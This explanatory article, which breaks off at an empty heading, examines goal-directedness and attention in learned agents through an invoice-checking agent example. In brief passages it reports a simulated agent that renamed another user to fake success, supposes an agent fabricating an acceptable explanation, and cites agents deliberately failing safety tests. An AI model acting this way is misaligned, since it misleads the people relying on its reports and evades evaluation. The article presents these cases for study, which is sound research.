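# How goal-directed learned agents allocate attention and select tools

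## Learned agents, goals and tools

A learned agent is a system whose way of acting came from training rather than from hand-written rules, and whose actions affect its later inputs. Examples include a program that has learned to play a video game and a language model that can search the web and run code. The language model is also a software agent, meaning that it has no body and acts only through text, code and program interfaces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act.

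Research on goal-directed control in learned agents examines how an agent's goal shapes the information it uses and the actions it takes. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, language modelling, and the psychology of animals and people. One example can illustrate most of the terms.

### An invoice with a wrong total

An accountant asks a language-model agent why the total on invoice 4417 is wrong. The invoice is for €12,480. The agent has a folder of 300 documents (contracts, price lists, delivery notes, minutes of meetings, travel receipts) and six tools. A tool is an external function that the agent can call to achieve a goal.

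| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back, or what changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger query | An invoice or order number | The matching entries in the accounts |
| File reader | A file name | The text of that document |
| Code runner | A short program | The program's output |
| Web search | A search phrase | A list of pages with extracts |
| Email | An address and a message | A message goes out; a reply may follow |
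| Calendar | A date range or a new event | Existing appointments, or an added one |

The agent's first input is one long text containing general instructions from whoever set the agent up, the definitions of the six tools, the names of the 300 files and the accountant's question, but not the files' contents. According to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents often keep file paths or links at hand and load the contents only when needed.

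Anthropic's *Define tools* lists three main parts of a tool definition: a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the inputs it accepts. For the ledger tool, these might be the name `ledger_query`, the description "Returns the accounting entries for one invoice or purchase order", and a schema with a single required field, `number`. The model never receives the tool's code, so if the description is wrong, the model has nothing to check it against until a result comes back.

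From this input, the model outputs a structured request to call `ledger_query` with `number` set to 4417. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, code outside the model then performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Van Duijn and colleagues call this outside code the harness. It builds the prompt, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task and starts the next turn.

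The ledger shows that the company ordered 40 units at €240 each, with 20% tax, and expected to pay €11,520. The harness completes one turn of the loop by adding the call and its result to the text and sending all of it back to the model. On the second turn, the model calls the file reader on the invoice and gets 40 units at €260. That explains the €960 difference but not where the €260 came from, so an old price list that was one file name among 300 is now worth opening. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call. By default, a Claude model decides on every turn whether to call a tool or answer. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, it usually calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the text, and otherwise replies directly.

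### Policy, context and reward

An agent's policy is the mapping from its inputs to the probabilities of its actions. On the second turn above, the policy might give 0.7 to reading the invoice, 0.2 to a further ledger query and 0.1 to everything else. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write it as π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of action a at step t given the context c, where

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

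The o's are observations, such as the accountant's question or a ledger entry, and the a's are the agent's own earlier actions. For a language model, the context consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change between turns, so an earlier discovery can influence a later action only if some trace of it is in the context. The context has limited space, and the work of processing it grows faster than its length. As Anthropic points out, a transformer can relate every token to every other, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 tokens make ten billion.

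Some of an agent's actions change only its own context. Yao and colleagues let their agent produce "thoughts" of this kind, such as "the unit prices differ, so find the price list". They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, to alternate thoughts with searches of Wikipedia. On a test of checking factual claims, this gave 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for reasoning without searches. On questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse, with 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failures on those questions, invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without searches and none of those with searches, but 23% of the failures with searches followed a search that had returned nothing useful. PaLM had no training in tool use, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. The errors are more informative because they show that an agent's choice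 of search can lead to mistakes in its later steps.

Reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent did. Training then changes the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the quantity to maximise as

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here E is the average over possible courses of events, R is the reward, and s is the state of the world, of which the agent sees only part. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps after the start adds 0.9³, or 0.729. In their scheme, the agent receives a reward for completing the task, may receive smaller ones for progress along the way, and receives zero for every other step. A training run on invoice problems might give a reward of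 1 for the correct explanation and 0.1 for opening a relevant document.

### Two kinds of learned agent

Some learned agents are trained entirely in a simulated environment, such as a simple maze on a grid. The agent observes the squares around it, moves one square at a time and receives a reward at the exit. It moves roughly at random at first. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely and the others less likely. Researchers like such agents because they control the whole setup and can move the exit, block a corridor or change what the reward is for, then watch what the trained policy does.

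Language-model agents are trained in several stages. They first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a form of imitation. They are then usually trained on example answers, and after that by reward. Reward training originally scored a single response to a single prompt, but the newer form scores whole sequences of actions, in which the model calls tools and sees only part of the situation at any moment. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of *WebShop*, a simulated online shop that is a standard setting for such agents. The model reads the task and a page, outputs a search or a click, and receives the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over.

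A language model's tool choices are harder to explain than a maze agent's. The maze agent's habits come from its reward and its maze, whereas a language model may favour a tool because of the text it imitated, the examples it was given or the rewards it received. Anthropic states that its models call some standard tools, such as its text editor, more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because the models were trained on thousands of successful runs that used those exact tool definitions.

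### What happens inside the model

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that most language models use. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack then adds to that vector. The running total at a given position is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, which is also how the model produces a tool call.

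Positions in the text exchange information through the attention formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at every position. Loosely, the query represents the information needed at a position, the key represents the information available there, and the value represents the information passed on from it. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, and d is the number of components in a query or a key.

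In an example with the three tokens "invoice total wrong" and d = 4, the query at "wrong" is (1, 1, 1, 1). To get a key's raw score, we multiply the query and the key component by component and add up the products.

| Token | Key | Raw score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| total | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
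| wrong | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output at "wrong" is the weighted sum of the values, (0.335, 0.755), and most of it comes from "total". Without the division by √4, the weights would be 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016, with even more of the weight on "total". Raw scores tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model's parameters. They also prevent each position in the text being generated from drawing on later positions by setting the scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The query at "total" could therefore use "invoice" and "total" but not "wrong".

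A real model repeats this computation many times. The original transformer ran eight attention heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. The resulting attention weights are intermediate values in the model's calculations. The kind of attention that matters for agents is the selection of some of the available information to guide what the agent does next. There are rival theories of this kind of attention. It includes choices that no single table of weights records, such as leaving 290 files unopened.

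One of the two basic ways to connect hidden states with behaviour is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) trained a probe on the final-layer hidden state at the moment of decision to predict whether the model would pick the right tool. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On artificial tasks, the probe scored 0.97 and 0.98 on two models, and about 0.5 when Chen shuffled the labels as a check. On tasks from a public function-calling benchmark, it scored only 0.74 and 0.86.

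A probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate program given only the user's request could identify the required tool about as well as a probe of the model's hidden state. The probe may therefore have picked up only the topic of the request.

Steering gets round this by changing the internal activity during use and observing what happens to the behaviour. Wu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that called for tool A, did the same for tool B, and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state for a new request:

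h ← h + α(h_B − h_A)

The factor α sets the strength of the steering. In one small model, steering caused the request "What is the weather in Tokyo?" to produce a call to the search tool, with "weather in Tokyo" as the search phrase. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of 210 tool pairs, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not merely on disturbing the model. Steering shows that an internal difference can alter a choice, but it takes further argument to show whether the unaltered model relies on that difference.

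### Four things that go by the name of the agent's goal

An agent's "goal" can mean its instruction, such as "Find out why the total on invoice 4417 is wrong." Technical papers often use the word this way. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the goal is a description in ordinary language that the policy receives at the start, and the reward is separate. An instruction is text in the context, next to tool definitions and file contents, and nothing guarantees that the agent will act on it. Instructions also leave a good deal out. The one about the invoice, for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may write to the supplier.

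Others use "goal" to mean the reward from training. That reward explains how the policy came about, but the agent usually receives no reward when it opens a file to answer the accountant's question. A policy rewarded for matching a reference explanation might now work towards true explanations, explanations that resemble the reference ones, or no outcome at all.

In a third use, a goal is what an observer attributes to the agent. The accountant sees the agent query the ledger, read the invoice and open a price list, and she concludes that it is trying to find the source of the error. An agent trying to produce any explanation she will accept could take the same three actions. If the price list were missing, the first agent would report the gap and the second would make something up. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case of this sort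 from a simulated workplace, where an agent that could not find a particular user renamed someone else to match. Until then, an observer could reasonably have thought it was trying to reach the right person.

Finally, something inside the agent produces the behaviour. It might be a representation of an outcome, such as knowing the cause of the discrepancy, that the model uses to weigh its options. Or it might be a set of associations that makes the words "invoice" and "total" trigger a ledger query, whatever the query is likely to return. Theories of goal-directedness depend on this distinction. In the strict sense, a goal is an outcome whose value to the agent explains why it acts as it does. An observer's attribution is then a hypothesis about the goal, and the instruction and the reward are evidence for or against that hypothesis.

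### Information in, action out

By its third turn, the invoice agent has a question, a ledger entry, an invoice and 299 unread documents. It has to select which lines already in its context will shape the next output, and which unread documents are worth bringing in. It also has to choose which of its six tools to call and with what input, or whether to stop and answer. These choices overlap because some actions exist to get information. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions on its environment into those that acquire information and those that change the environment's state. Calling the file reader, for example, is a tool choice on this turn that determines what the agent can attend to on the next.

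## What makes control goal-directed

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a goal explains what an agent does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the precise definition of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem. Researchers can measure a system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. But an invoice agent could have a long time horizon whether it is trying to find the true cause of the discrepancy or just an explanation the accountant will accept.

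Five definitions of goal-directedness give different answers, and four awkward cases bring out the differences:

- A thermostat switches a heater on below 20 °C and off above it.
- A lookup table copies a planner. Someone runs a planning program in every situation it might meet and writes down its choices, and the table then gives the same choices without any planning.
- A competent agent does not try. It could trace the €260 price to an old price list, but it replies with a guess.
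- A well-trained habit leads an agent to query the ledger whenever the word "invoice" appears, whatever the question is.

### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain actions that would otherwise overshoot it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* (Pickering) traces the paper to a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

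When a room is at 17 °C and the target is 20 °C, the heater runs until the three-degree gap closes. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". A machine aimed in advance at a glowing object may hit it without feedback, because no signal from the object corrects the machine on the way.

### Knowledge of an outcome, and its value

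Psychologists of animal learning, including Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, call an action goal-directed if it meets two conditions. The animal must act on knowledge that the action causes the outcome, and the action must depend on the outcome's current value to the animal. When a stimulus triggers an action regardless of the outcome's current value, control is cue-driven, which in animals and people is called habit.

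Suppose a rat can press a lever that delivers a food pellet 60% of the time, or pull a chain that delivers sugar water 90% of the time. A pellet is worth 1 to the rat and sugar water 0.5. The lever then has an expected value of 0.60 and the chain 0.45, so a goal-directed rat presses the lever. If the rat has just eaten so many pellets that another is worth only 0.5, the lever's value falls to 0.30 and the rat should switch to the chain. It should also switch if a pellet is still worth 1 but it learns that the lever now works only 40% of the time. A rat with a lever-pressing habit keeps pressing in both cases.

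The two rats behave identically until something changes. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) cite Heyes and Dickinson's argument that researchers can test for intentions in animals only under strict laboratory conditions. An animal walking up to food is therefore weak evidence of intention by itself.

### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. To qualify, the invoice agent would have to consider several tool calls, estimate the result of each, score those results against an objective like "know the cause of the discrepancy" and output the best call. Behaviour that happens to maximise an objective isn't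 enough, because the definition concerns the algorithm the system runs.

A definition of this kind is useful because nearly any behaviour maximises some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, if we can choose the function after the fact. A stone lying still, for example, maximises a function that rewards lying still. The definition is also useful because systems can pursue a goal badly. If the invoice agent opens an irrelevant contract, that action alone doesn't show whether it is searching clumsily for the cause or not searching for it at all.

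However, it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and equally unclear for a network with billions of weights. Search may also be too weak a requirement for goal-directedness. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues summarise Richard Ngo's account of a goal-directed system, which includes self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. They note that this is a much stronger notion of agency than their own and that each property is open to interpretation.

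### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this approach into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They choose a utility function U and compare two predictions of the agent's actions, one from the hypothesis that it is optimising U and one from pure chance. An agent may pursue U with any degree of skill, so the hypothesis has to cover them all. For each level of expected utility that is possible in the situation, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score uses whichever of these model policies predicts the agent best:

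MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | x) − log 1/n ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, m is a model policy, d is the action the agent takes, x is the information it has at that point and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent actually does. For a single decision, the model policies have the form

m(d | x) = exp(β u(d, x)) / Σ exp(β u(d′, x)),

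where u is the expected utility of an action, the sum runs over all the available actions d′, and β represents how reliably the agent picks the better one.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, because exp(0.69) = 2, exp(−0.69) = 0.5, and 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is

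0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.

Under pure chance it is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. They defend this because neither result is likely to be an accident, and suggest adding a minus sign if the two need to be distinguished. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. The maximum score grows with the number of options and decisions, so one choice among six tools can score at most log 6, or 1.79, and three such choices can score at most 5.38.

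Another test of the measure used a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. As the goal widened from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies reach an easy goal. A small neural network was then trained to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, and the score for that function stayed at about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like strong pursuit of a narrower goal than the one in the reward.

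A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. If the utility function can be flexible enough, any policy that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for "pursuing" its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs. For an agent that takes instructions, they advise including the instruction among the measured variables.

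### Changing the world and watching the policy

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

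In their worked example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 by going right and 0.30 by going left. These two probabilities swap if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, or instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The mouse is an agent by this definition if, given enough trials to learn about either change, it responds by going left.

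A further intervention distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenter makes cheese equally likely on both squares, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton's procedure requires someone to decide in advance which variables count as "mechanisms", the rules connecting causes to effects. MacDermott and colleagues object that we can draw the same system with or without such variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The procedure also gives only a yes or no, whereas their measure comes in degrees.

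### The hard cases

| | Feedback | Knowledge and value | Internal search | Prediction | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only with its designers |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only with its maker |
| Competent agent that does not try | No | No | Not for this goal | Depends how it fails | No |
| Well-trained habit | In part | No | No | Yes, in familiar conditions | Only through retraining |

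The knowledge-and-value, search and adaptation definitions agree far more with one another than with the other two. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues argue that the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together make up an agent. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning stop adapting once training ends, so they consider the whole training process to be the agent.

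The knowledge-and-value and adaptation criteria agree because the two changes in the mouse experiment test both conditions from animal learning. Changing the ice alters what a move brings about, so if the mouse responds, that is evidence that it knows the outcome of its moves. A response to moving the cheese is evidence that value matters, because the cheese's position affects the value of being on the right-hand square.

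A large enough lookup table can meet both of these definitions without any internal search. MEG depends only on the policy, so a planner and a table that copies its policy exactly have the same score. A simple table would fail the mouse experiment because its entries are fixed, but its maker could add entries for every possible state of the ice and every position of the cheese, and let the table take these as inputs. It would then pass every behavioural test that the planner passes, and only an examination of its workings would show that it never compares two options. A neural network trained in enough different situations could resemble this larger table.

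The agent that doesn't try meets only the knowledge half of the knowledge-and-value definition. It knows which file would reveal the cause, but it doesn't value revealing the cause enough to act. Its MEG depends on how it fails. If it calls tools at random, the score is about 0, but if it avoids the right tool every time, the score can be as high as for an agent that always picks it. Failure is also hard to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, or may fail a safety test because failing serves a different goal.

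Habits can include feedback. A driver who sets off for the office out of habit on her day off still uses what she sees to stay on the road, but that feedback doesn't explain why she is going there. An agent in the habit of querying the ledger may have a high MEG as long as the accountant asks about invoices, because the ledger is the right tool for most of those questions. If the accountant starts asking about tax law, the score drops, even though the agent hasn't changed.

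### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score such as MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with situations in which trying makes no difference. If there is no cheese, a stone replaces the mouse, or both directions lead into a black hole, random behaviour is as good as any other. MEG is 0 in such cases, but they object that 0 is also the highest score available there. The best reply is that the situation provides no evidence either way, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. We can put the mouse somewhere its choices matter, or use Tom Everitt and colleagues' measure, which adjusts for what an agent is able to do. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves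 describe these problems as technical and easy to address.

Their point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now rather than later. We can always add another statement to a goal described by a list of statements, and the behaviour so far may fit both versions. Experiments can distinguish between particular candidates, for instance by offering the mouse a different cheese or the same cheese an hour later. Similarly, the invoice agent's two possible goals predict different behaviour when the price list is missing. But no set of experiments will exclude every possible refinement, and in the cliff experiment the best-fitting goal was narrower than the reward for which the policy was optimal. This premise does rule out a complete and final description of an agent's goal, but we can still say that one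 of two stated goals predicts behaviour better than the other.

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If both mice want the cheese and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, the graph of causes contains loops, and the standard calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit on measuring groups of agents. But a quantity can exist even if computing it is impractical, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". The difficulty may not arise for one agent with a folder of documents.

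They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since a network that sorts points into two groups isn't acting to bring anything about. Weights are also a difficult place to look for goals. Arghal and colleagues instead probed the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, while it moved through a grid written out as text. They recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map. This counters the claim that probes find nothing relevant to goals, but finding the goal's location in the agent's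 internal activity doesn't prove that the agent values reaching it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. In work they cite on real mice, brain activity tracked progress through a task, and the animals did not need to represent the goal explicitly. Both examples count against definitions that require an explicit internal objective. They count much less against the adaptation definition, since an experimenter can move the cheese and see how the mouse responds without knowing how it represents the cheese.

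If, as Dennett argues, attributing a goal is justified by the predictions it gives, then two different attributions that predict equally well are equally justified, and a score depends on the observer's choice of model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds by treating the measure as a way to make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Once we fix the policy, the situation and the utility function, everyone who does the calculation for the 80% mouse gets 0.19.

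Some reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate to model these as two agents with different aims or, in less detail, as a single agent that seeks reward. But modelling only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The choice of description is therefore partly up to us, though experiments can show that we have chosen badly. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, but they prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents.

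### Selecting tools and information

The knowledge-and-value definition matters most for tool choice. An agent that chooses the ledger query in a goal-directed way must use some knowledge of what the query returns and choose it because that result is useful for the task. An experimenter could test this by swapping what the ledger and web search tools do, along with their descriptions, and seeing whether the agent switches to the tool that now returns accounting entries.

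Applying this to a language model means dealing with Kenton and colleagues' verdict on trained policies. The model's overall policy doesn't change after training, but a new tool definition in its context can change its choice. Whether that counts as adaptation depends on whether we mean a change in the whole policy or in how the agent does the current task. The narrower sense is more useful for studying tool choice, although it also counts the large lookup table as adaptive.

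The other definitions are harder to apply to choices about information. Feedback can correct an action that is under way, but an agent with 299 unread files has to choose one before it receives any signal about which contains the cause. It could choose by internal search, comparing what each file is likely to reveal, but training could also make its choices sensitive to the value of the answer without an explicit comparison.

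A different difficulty with MEG is that its score doesn't show whether an agent pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables account for the entire connection between an agent's decisions and an outcome, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. So if the text in the context accounts for the entire connection between the files opened and the correctness of the answer, an agent working towards a correct answer will score at least as high for gathering text. To find out whether gathering text is itself the goal, we could tell the agent that the accountant has already found the cause and no longer needs an answer, and see whether it keeps opening price lists.

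## What attention is in an agent without sense organs

A person checking invoice 4417 would attend to the €260 unit price and ignore the supplier's address. The invoice agent has no eyes or ears, so it has no attention if attention means looking or listening.

The philosopher Wayne Wu defines attention in a way that doesn't depend on the senses. In *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011), he argues that to attend to something is, roughly, to select it to guide a response. Other philosophers dispute this, and some psychologists doubt that "attention" names one thing.

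### The Many-Many Problem

Wu's example is a person who sees a football and a basketball and can kick either ball with either leg. That makes four possible actions, and the person can perform only one at a time. Wu calls the task of getting from many inputs and many possible responses to a single action the Many-Many Problem. The invoice agent faces a small version of it with two facts from the invoice and two tools:

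| | Call the file reader | Call the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | Open the price list | Ask the supplier about the price |
| Delivery date | Open the delivery note | Ask the supplier about the delivery |

If the harness accepts one call per turn, one of the facts has to guide one of the calls, or nothing happens.

Something also has to favour one pairing over the others. Wu calls any internal factor that does this a bias in his *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, and an intention is one example. If the agent intends to find the cause of a wrong total, the price is more likely to guide its next step than the delivery date. Wu's encyclopedia article *Attention* (2024) illustrates other biases with the fable of a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey starves unless something leads it to one bale, such as an arbitrary decision to go left or a ray of sun that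 lights up one of them.

An agent attends to the input in whichever pairing of input and action is selected. If the price guides the call to the file reader, the agent is attending to the price. In a blog post, *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu describes attention as part of the action rather than something added to it, so we don't need to look for a separate inner process that picks out the price beforehand.

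Intentions usually leave out details that the action needs. A person who intends to pick up a glass doesn't intend to open her fingers to a particular width, but the width of the glass still guides her grip. Similarly, the agent may intend only to explain a wrong total, but it still has to put 4417 in the `number` field of the ledger query. Wu counts the selection of such details as attention, even when the person is unaware of it.

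Wu also distinguishes what an agent attends to from what directs its attention. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the rule of inference as a further premise, the tortoise demands another rule to connect that one, and so on without end. Wu answers that knowing a rule can direct attention to the right premises without the rule being one of them. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its instructions and its evidence are text in the same context. The accountant's question biases the agent's attention toward the price, but the agent also attends to the question itself when it copies the invoice number into a tool call.

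### Selection without senses

Older theories of attention started from a limit on processing. In 1950s experiments, people heard different speech in each ear and repeated one stream aloud. They could report little about the other beyond features such as its pitch. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that the auditory system can't fully process both streams, so a filter blocks one early on.

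Wu argues that agents would need to select even if their processing capacity were unlimited. A person whose brain could work out four possible kicks at once still couldn't perform them all. The argument applies to a transformer, which processes every token in its context on every turn but still has to choose a tool call.

People can attend to memories, so selection doesn't require a stimulus that is still present. In one kind of experiment Wu describes, people see a set of coloured circles, which then disappear. An arrow points to where one of the circles was, a second set appears, and the participants report whether a colour has changed. They do better when the arrow has pointed to the relevant circle, even though that circle had disappeared before the arrow appeared.

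Wu describes any case of attention by who attends, how, to what, and for which response. For example, the invoice agent might attend to the €260 price by reading it from its context, in order to open a price list.

The first of these answers is the most doubtful, because Wu's definition concerns a psychological subject. A machine that sorts gumballs by size selects without attending, and so does a single neuron that responds to one stimulus. He argues that if a subsystem selected the width of the glass without involving the person, the grasp would not be the person's action. By this reasoning, a single attention head in a transformer can't attend to anything, and only the agent as a whole might.

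Whether a language-model agent is a subject in this sense is an open question. Wu accepts unconscious attention, so a lack of consciousness wouldn't necessarily rule an agent out. He cites experiments in which people correct their pointing when a target shifts during an eye movement, even though they don't notice the shift. Whether or not an agent counts as a subject, it can meet the functional half of his definition, in which information guides a response. Experiments on software can test that half.

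### Is attending itself an action?

Aaron Henry's *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge* raises a dilemma for Wu's account. If attending is an action, and every action requires attention, then attending requires an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent has no part in the selection, and on Wu's account whatever follows isn't an action either.

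Henry expects Wu to avoid the problem by treating attention as a component of action, and Wu largely does so in an online exchange with him. On this view, attending to the ball is part of kicking it, and a part of an action doesn't need its own act of selection. Henry objects that people sometimes attend to a thing for its own sake, in which case attending seems to be the whole action. Wu replies that he doubts anyone attends without some further output, such as a sharper perception of the thing.

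They also disagree about biased competition, a theory of how the brain selects among objects. Some visual neurons give an intermediate response when two objects compete for them, one that they respond to strongly and one that they respond to weakly. When an animal prepares to act on one of the objects, these neurons respond almost as if the other were absent. Henry identifies attention with this altered state, whereas Wu had said that attention guides such changes. Wu answers that the intention to act resolves the competition, and that their remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call attention.

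The regress is less of a threat to the invoice agent. When the agent opens the price list, the file's name guides the call, and the model selects that name as part of computing the call, without needing an earlier action to do so. The agent's written thoughts are roughly like attending for its own sake, since they can make one fact more prominent in its context.

### Attention that leads to nothing

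Denis Buehler argues in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* (2018) that attention doesn't require a response. His example is a driver who is watching the traffic when a bright advertisement flashes. Her attention jumps to it without her moving her eyes, then returns to the road. Vision scientists distinguish a goal-driven system that takes about 300 milliseconds to direct attention from a reflex-like one that takes 100 to 120. People usually can't suppress the reflex-like system even when they know it will interfere with what they are doing.

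Buehler considers several responses that Wu says might accompany capture, including turning towards the object, thinking about it and keeping its image in mind, but none seems necessary. The driver may forget the advertisement at once, and spiders' attention can be captured although they are unlikely to have thoughts like ours. Wu could count any mental processing of the advertisement as a response, but then far too much would qualify as attention.

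This is a strong objection to the claim that all attention is selection for action. Wu's later work puts more weight on the weaker claim that selecting something to guide an action is enough for attending to it. Captured attention doesn't contradict the weaker claim, but Buehler's *Seeing Circles* disputes it too, arguing that cognitive science allows people to select something for a task without attending to it. Critics of Wu also cite a party guest who takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter while absorbed in conversation. Wu replies that she attends to the glass automatically. People's eyes jump up to three times a second, and they are aware of almost none of these movements.

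The weaker claim is more useful for software. Under it, we can say that the agent attended to the price if the price guided its call. It leaves open whether a flashing banner on a web page could capture the agent's attention without affecting anything it does. Researchers detect capture in people partly through its effects on speed and accuracy, so a claim that software has undergone capture would need a comparable measure.

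### Actions with no alternatives

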